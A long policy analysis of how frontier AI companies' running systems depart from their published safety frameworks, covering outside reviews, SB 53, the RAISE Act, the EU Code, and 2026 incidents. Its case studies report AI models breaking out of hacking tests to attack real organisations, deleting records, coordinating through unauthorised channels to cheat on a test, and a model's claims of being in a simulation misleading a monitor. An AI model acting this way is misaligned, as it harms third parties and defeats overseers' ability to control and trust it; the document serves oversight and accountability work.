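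By this standard, METR's October review provides very limited assurance about the running system, since it relied on one document that Anthropic wrote. The November review provides more, but it covered only one period and used data that Anthropic supplied. An auditor at the highest level would need a source of evidence that the company couldn't easily alter, such as attested hardware or direct access to the counts from the model servers.

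In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) break a compliance review into separate decisions, including who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees and what the company discloses. They suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each decision. A company could start with a small review and expand the parts that turn out to matter most. However, it might keep the minimalist options and advertise the result as a full review, so a published grade would be useful.

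### Cost, secrecy and dependence

The security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

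Six people can test a few important claims well, though he is right that they can't examine everything. Some of the benefit of a review also comes from the company's own preparation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious. Software can help a small team examine more, but a reviewer who uses the company's model for this has to trust that the model reports what it finds.

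Another objection is that outside reviewers could leak secrets. METR works with several competing AI companies, and attackers who can't get into a developer's network may try a reviewer's instead. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and invested more in security.

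Anthropic's arrangement addresses much of the concern about secrecy. The evaluators use Anthropic's hardware under binding agreements that restrict what they can share. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. With these precautions, secrecy is a better reason to control how reviewers work than to keep them out.

The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers depend on the company they review. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and because the company can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to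 recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standards for financial auditors.

During the November work, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the acceleration report, who declined it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR has since changed its rules so that a person in this position would have to withdraw. It also told Mother Jones that, to limit such pressures, it takes no money from AI companies and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations.

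METR's findings are better evidence of its independence than its rules are. It called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and concluded that the August report understated the acceleration. An organisation eager to please Anthropic would probably not have published those findings. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's criterion that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially.

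However, METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic does not answer Gyges' point about authority. METR can publish an objection to a redaction, but it can't restore the text. If Anthropic ended its access, METR could protest publicly, but its work inside the company would stop.

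## When the law holds a company to its own framework

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to take a large AI company to court for breaking its own safety framework. METR can publish its objections, but it can't fine Anthropic or order the company to turn a classifier back on.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models.

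The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection for any of them, so the company's own wording largely determines its legal duty. The imaginary company's nine-hour failure would violate a promise to screen all customer traffic, but probably not a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

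A company can also change its framework without anyone's permission, even to weaken it. It must review the framework once a year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether it complies with its framework. The ban exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the imaginary company announces in July that it screened every request from April to June. If nobody there knew about the failure, the exemption might apply. But if comparing two of the company's logs would have revealed the failure and nobody compared them, the attorney general could argue that the statement wasn't reasonable. The exemption covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a company that breaks its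 framework by accident.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. A company has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
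- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A classifier that stops working isn't a critical safety incident in itself, however long it stays off. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

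In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's SB 53 didn't require a report, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of test. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. But to be reportable, the incident would still have to involve such deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk, so KQED may well be right that no report was required.

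OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the incident it asked California to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information.

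### Penalties and enforcement in California

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, this is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a court might treat the nine-hour failure as one violation or as thousands. Employees who manage these risks can report a violation to the attorney general and sue a company that retaliates against them, but they can't sue over the violation itself.

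The state has no routine way to check whether companies comply. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement that companies undergo independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expects enforcement to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". That fairly describes how a case would start, but once the attorney general suspects something, he can subpoena a company's records, which METR cannot do.

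By early October 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bills signed in California normally take effect the following January, so SB 53 is probably still in force in its original form in December 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of SB 53, including the duty to comply with a published framework and the ban on false statements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than SB 53 in several ways that matter for conformance.

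Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which should make it harder to rely on a phrase like "appropriate safeguards". They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which means they can't extend the deadline by putting off a decision about what to call the incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and large developers pay its costs.

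New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. As in California, the law gives members of the public no right to sue over violations.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect the models and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it meets the Act.

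The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these regimes and finds an emerging consensus on the broad approach but disagreement over definitions and scope.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories must write a framework, implement it and give the AI Office access to it. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on this chapter, with example wording and placeholder sections. A company using it would still have to supply many of the details that determine what conformance means.

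The chapter also requires a security goal that specifies which attackers a company's protections should withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. This goal is closer to RAND's security levels than to a list of controls, but the Code does not assign companies a level. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers ordinary employees but not sophisticated insiders. Whether that is enough depends on how the AI Office interprets "insider threats".

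The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, must be reported within five days even if nobody gets hurt. California would require a report on stolen weights only if the theft led to death or injury, or met another part of its definition of a reportable incident.

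Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate a model is probably more useful than the fines for checking a running system, because it means the Commission doesn't have to rely on the company's description.

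| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
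| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office for filing duties | European Commission, through the AI Office |

### Federal pre-emption

The US Congress could override the state laws, but it hasn't done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order assigned a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The order can lead to lawsuits against states, but it doesn't repeal their laws.

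The bill most relevant to SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The office of Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, said it would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would also require companies to undergo review by independent verification organisations, which SB 53 doesn't require, so replacing the state laws wouldn't necessarily weaken every protection.

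On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in place. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In early December there was still no comprehensive federal law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The accord that the leading AI companies signed with Trump in September mentions "robust internal controls", but it is voluntary.

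### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking that framework and therefore violating SB 53.

The disputed provision requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for models with High cyber capability. The Midas Project reads it as applying to every such model. OpenAI reads it as applying only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It stated this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety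 law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, considered the wording unambiguous.

The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording. OpenAI's framework lists the safeguards under High cyber capability and ties them to large-scale internal use, but OpenAI's reading adds a second condition. A company can reasonably clarify an unclear rule, but it should do so before it needs the exception. OpenAI could have amended the framework, as SB 53 allows, and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point when he said the law lets companies change their plans as needed, but not violate or lie about them.

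OpenAI also had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is mixed. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the model better at sabotage than earlier models, though rarely deceptive. But it solved none of the long, multi-stage hacking scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular.

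OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as present unless it could rule it out, even its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards.

It is still unclear what a court would decide. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they can hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 doesn't specify which approach applies to a company's framework. A court would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and what safeguards they had, and outsiders can't see either.

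An accusation that a document is missing is easier to check. In July 2026, the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the same law by failing to publish required transparency information, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The law requires a developer to publish this information no later than the model's release, and anyone can look for it on the company's website.

### What the attorney general has done since

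In February, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. No public action over that release appears to have followed. His office has instead pursued OpenAI over the security incidents later in the year.

By the end of September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into incidents and risks involving the company's models. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and looked forward to providing information.

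California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

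A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, such as the right to safety. To prove one, the state doesn't have to show that a company broke its own framework, so the meaning of a disputed clause may matter much less. SB 53 still allows such claims because its duties add to those in other laws. This could make ordinary law a greater threat to an AI company than SB 53, at least when a failure harms somebody. When a classifier fails without any known harm, a nuisance claim is harder to pursue, so the duty to comply with a framework matters more.

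### A second framework for legal purposes

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have two frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53. It describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from hacking, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework.

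A company has good reasons to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. The laws require companies to cover certain subjects and use certain definitions, which may not suit a policy that researchers use to make decisions. A voluntary policy can also include experimental commitments that a company would be reluctant to make if every mistake could lead to a penalty. But keeping two documents also lets a company choose which promises to put in the one that the law most clearly enforces.

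OpenAI identifies the Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU. It differs from the Preparedness Framework in both directions:

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
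| Scale of severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes harm above 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Safeguards | Different requirements for High and Critical models | "Appropriate" mitigations that reduce risk to acceptable levels |
| Internal use | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of High cyber models; safeguards during development of Critical models | Covered "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |

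The legal document is stricter in some ways, since it covers more kinds of harm and sets a lower threshold for severe harm. It also commits OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. But some of its risk tiers are exploratory, and it rarely specifies which safeguard a model in a given tier must have.

The difference matters most for internal use. Suppose OpenAI gave thousands of employees a model with High cyber capability and no safeguards against misaligned behaviour. This would breach the Preparedness Framework on its natural reading, but OpenAI could argue that the Governance Framework does not cover such a case.

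The attorney general could argue that the wording of OpenAI's framework is too narrow to meet SB 53's content requirements, whether or not OpenAI follows the framework. The law requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's statement of scope mentions only that internal risk.

Having two documents also complicates the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. If the Governance Framework was already OpenAI's legal framework in February, a breach of the Preparedness Framework wouldn't automatically violate the duty to comply. The state could reply that the two documents are connected, since OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of its governance. The ban on false statements could also apply, because it covers what a company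 says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. If OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework and knew that it didn't, it couldn't defend itself by pointing to a second framework.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

Suppose two companies run the same classifier on 98% of their traffic. One has promised to cover all of it, and the other has promised "appropriate monitoring". Under SB 53, the first can face a penalty, while the second has probably complied. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the first company to weaken its promise. That would make its customers no safer, and they would lose a standard they could have used to detect the missing 2%.

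OpenAI's Governance Framework fits this prediction because it calls for "appropriate" mitigations and has limited coverage of internal use. It doesn't prove the prediction, because many of OpenAI's voluntary requirements are vague too. Companies have also weakened purely voluntary commitments, so removing liability would not guarantee ambitious promises. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a company with billions in revenue is probably more concerned about publicity and the risk of other lawsuits than about the fine.

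A promise that nobody can enforce still has some value, because employees can aim to meet it and journalists and reviewers can compare the company's conduct with it. But a company can break it whenever keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs it to be kept, so outsiders can't treat it as good evidence of what a system is doing today.

Someone other than the company could counter the lawyer's advice by setting a minimum level of detail. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular classifier into law, but a regulator could still require companies to state the coverage of whichever classifier they use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the level of detail in frameworks as one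 of the choices California must make as it implements SB 53. New York's new office could address the same question through its rules. If every large developer had to state its coverage, boundary and dates, a company could no longer avoid liability by leaving them out.

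## Cases in which running systems departed from written commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on one route to its models for about nine months, and the company had not noticed. If a regulator had required it to state the classifiers' coverage then, it would probably have given a wrong answer in good faith. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. In the same year, outsiders used one of its restricted models without permission, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests.

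### The eleven-month classifier gap

The ASL-3 standard of May 2025 allowed Anthropic to reduce safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting and log retention, gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic kept the safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the safeguards were to continue applying to its models "across the board".

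In practice, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. On these platforms, paid workers talk to a model and judge its answers to help the company improve it. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which draws on Anthropic's August Risk Report. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so they could ask about weapons.

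The cause was a flag, a setting attached to each request, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached any of the company's review systems. Some exemption for staff is defensible, and Anthropic had reserved a very narrow one in its 2023 policy, but the flag exempted tens of thousands of people who worked for outside vendors.

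On a natural reading, this breached the 2025 rule on trusted users. The vendors did the vetting, and many could not have screened out even the less capable of the two kinds of weapon-seeker that Anthropic plans for. Logging was also off, so neither of the rule's example controls provided equivalent assurance. As Anthropic could point out, no criterion in the standard required a classifier on every request, but the standard did require something in place of a missing classifier.

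The gap lasted eleven months, and a comparison limited to the classifier's own records could not have revealed it. The gap ended in the month that an outside tip led Anthropic to investigate contractors on the same platforms. The timing suggests a connection, although The Next Web doesn't report one.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report while the gap was still open. In August, it acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The match-or-report rule in its July 2026 policy would not catch a gap like this on its own, because the rule compares the running system with the report's description, and activity on a route the description leaves out cannot contradict that description.

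### What the later scan found

The platforms still held the raw transcripts, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to check every message people sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Number | How many staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
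| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts. The red-teaming transcripts are more troubling because Anthropic says in a footnote to the report that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person would have had a good excuse for asking about weapons, and their conversations would have been among the 378. If the 30 came from this group and all were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95%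 confidence. Staff could read the rest in a few days, but an attacker and a paid red-teamer can type the same question. Telling them apart requires knowing who they are, and Anthropic had left that to the vendors.

The conclusion also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Reading unflagged transcripts is a poor way to find out. If staff read 3,000 at random and found nothing, the dangerous share could still be as high as 0.1%, or more than 100,000 exchanges if that rate applied to all 133 million. A better test would be to hide a few hundred conversations with known dangerous content among the real ones and count how many the model flags. The scan also covered only people's messages, not the models' answers, so it could have missed dangerous replies to innocent-looking questions.

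Anthropic then revised its February rating, and now assesses the risk at that time as low rather than "very low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that this change concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. In a separate change in the same report, the rating for misalignment also went from very low to low.

A single step on the scale seems about right for the harm the gap probably did. The discovery matters more for what it implies about how well Anthropic knows its own system. The company writes that it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It overlooked a route with 50,000 users for eleven months, and it could more easily overlook one with far fewer.

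California's SB 53 was also in force for more than three months of the gap. Whether Anthropic violated the duty to comply with its framework depends on the wording of its Frontier Compliance Framework. The February rating was a public statement about catastrophic risk that turned out to be wrong. The law's good-faith exemption would depend on whether a reasonable company would have checked its contractors' platforms before publishing.

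### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to a small number of companies. The Next Web reports that Anthropic held the model back from general release specifically because it could carry out cyberattacks. The commitment was therefore about who could use the model.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to get in (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

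The August Risk Report probably describes the same incident. According to the report, Anthropic followed up an outside tip in April and found that a small number of its vendors' workers had used a security flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two. The dates fit Bloomberg's story well, but that story involves a forum member's credentials and the report describes a flaw that yielded a key, so these could be separate incidents.

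The contractors had got past the access restriction and reached a version of Mythos Preview that, on this route, also had no blocking biological classifiers.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. People had already been using the model for about two weeks, so the fast response did little to reduce the total exposure. Earlier detection would shorten such an incident much more than a faster response would.

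The review established that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks. What the users did with the model is less certain. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity purposes, and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Those are good evidence that the group had access, but they can't show everything it did in two weeks. Anthropic's usual logs would not show the group's full activity either if the requests carried the same internal flag as other traffic on the platforms.

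### Claude's hacking tests

AI companies measure how well a model can hack by giving it exercises in which it must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. They often switch off the safeguards that would stop a customer from doing this, because otherwise they would be testing the safeguards rather than the model's ability. Much of the protection then comes from isolating the test from the outside world. Anthropic lists this isolation, called sandboxing, among the blocking measures in its August Risk Report.

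In four of these exercises, all from the same outside partner, the written instructions said that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but internet access was available. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Four models attacked real systems in seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

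Anthropic found three of these incidents in July 2026. The earliest of the three had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. In August, Anthropic found the fourth, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic discovered the incidents through a review, not an alarm. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later. To save time, it had relied on an AI agent to search the roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the agent missed the set containing the fourth incident.

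The wider search of 481 million transcripts began with a scan for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses. It found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to show how reliably the method would catch unknown ones. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The method would also miss any incident that left none of the traces the first scan looked for.

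The letter from Casar's office criticised Anthropic because nothing in its answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair for the monitoring at the time, when Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The company has since run newer monitors on the old transcripts. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that:

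- its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour;
- the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents from the July report;
- the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of those three;
- a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others.

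The developers knew about these incidents before running the tests, so the monitors may do worse on new ones. The most informative result is the miss, which happened because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A model's explanation of its own actions has the same weakness as a log that a classifier keeps about itself, because both are produced by the system being examined.

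Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude had apparently believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted that it should not have based such strong claims only on Claude's stated beliefs.

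Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it had examined the January incident in less depth than the others. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. This investigation is separate from METR's reviews of the Risk Report.

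Anthropic has hardened its test environments and now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These changes address the misconfiguration, but isolation alone isn't enough. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an auditor who checked only whether the network settings matched the test plan might have found nothing wrong.

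The other rating change in the August report raised Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the incidents as a reason. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

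OpenAI said the test took place in a "highly isolated environment", and the attack on Hugging Face departed from that description more clearly than it breached the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use, and a hacking evaluation doesn't obviously count as such use.

OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the main one was a research model for internal use only, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. They were trying to cheat on the test, and they obtained information from Hugging Face that helped them score higher.

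*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company carefully monitored what agents did on Codex, its coding platform. Models undergoing evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default, even though they had reduced safeguards and had been told to hack.

The models first reached the internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it over a weekend, with AI agents carrying out thousands of actions. The only weekend between those dates began on 11 July, so the models had internet access for at least three days before the attack ended. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that it was responsible.

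The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. The company had noticed the intrusion and reported it to the police before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible. If the models had attacked a target with weaker security, the intrusion might have remained unexplained for much longer.

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated independently. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) notes that OpenAI, METR and Redwood all published detailed reports around the start of September, and that the escaped models had coordinated as a "collective". In Anthropic's incident, by contrast, each model worked alone. A monitoring system that judges each agent separately could miss a plan that several agents share.

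Like Anthropic, OpenAI changed its explanation as it learned more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Patching every flaw the models used would not necessarily stop them from looking for others. Both revisions are reasons to be careful with early incident reports, including those the law requires within days, because they may give the wrong cause.

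The reviews can't establish how many smaller incidents OpenAI missed. OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models, but that claim depends on how well it looked. The employee who spoke to Booth said "related incidents have been happening for a while". On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after the model got out of its sandbox.

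The most relevant change came in August, when OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. This covers the system that had been unmonitored. On 18 August, the company also said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily. The safety reviews before internal use that OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* would help less against a repeat of the July incident. Companies normally run dangerous-capability tests to inform such a review, so a model could escape from a test before the review.

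### Comparing the causes

Four causes recur in these cases: a misplaced boundary, an untracked exception, a missing log and a poorly monitored supplier.

| Case | Boundary | Exception | Log | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier gap | The February report left out the feedback platforms | A flag for internal use applied to contractors | The flag switched off logging | Vendors did the vetting, often badly |
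| Mythos Preview | Restricted access did not hold on the contractors' route | The model ran without biological classifiers | Unclear | Contractors misused their access |
| Claude's hacking tests | Monitoring covered only some evaluations | Reduced safeguards were deliberate | Transcripts existed, but nobody had searched them for this | The partner's environment had internet access |
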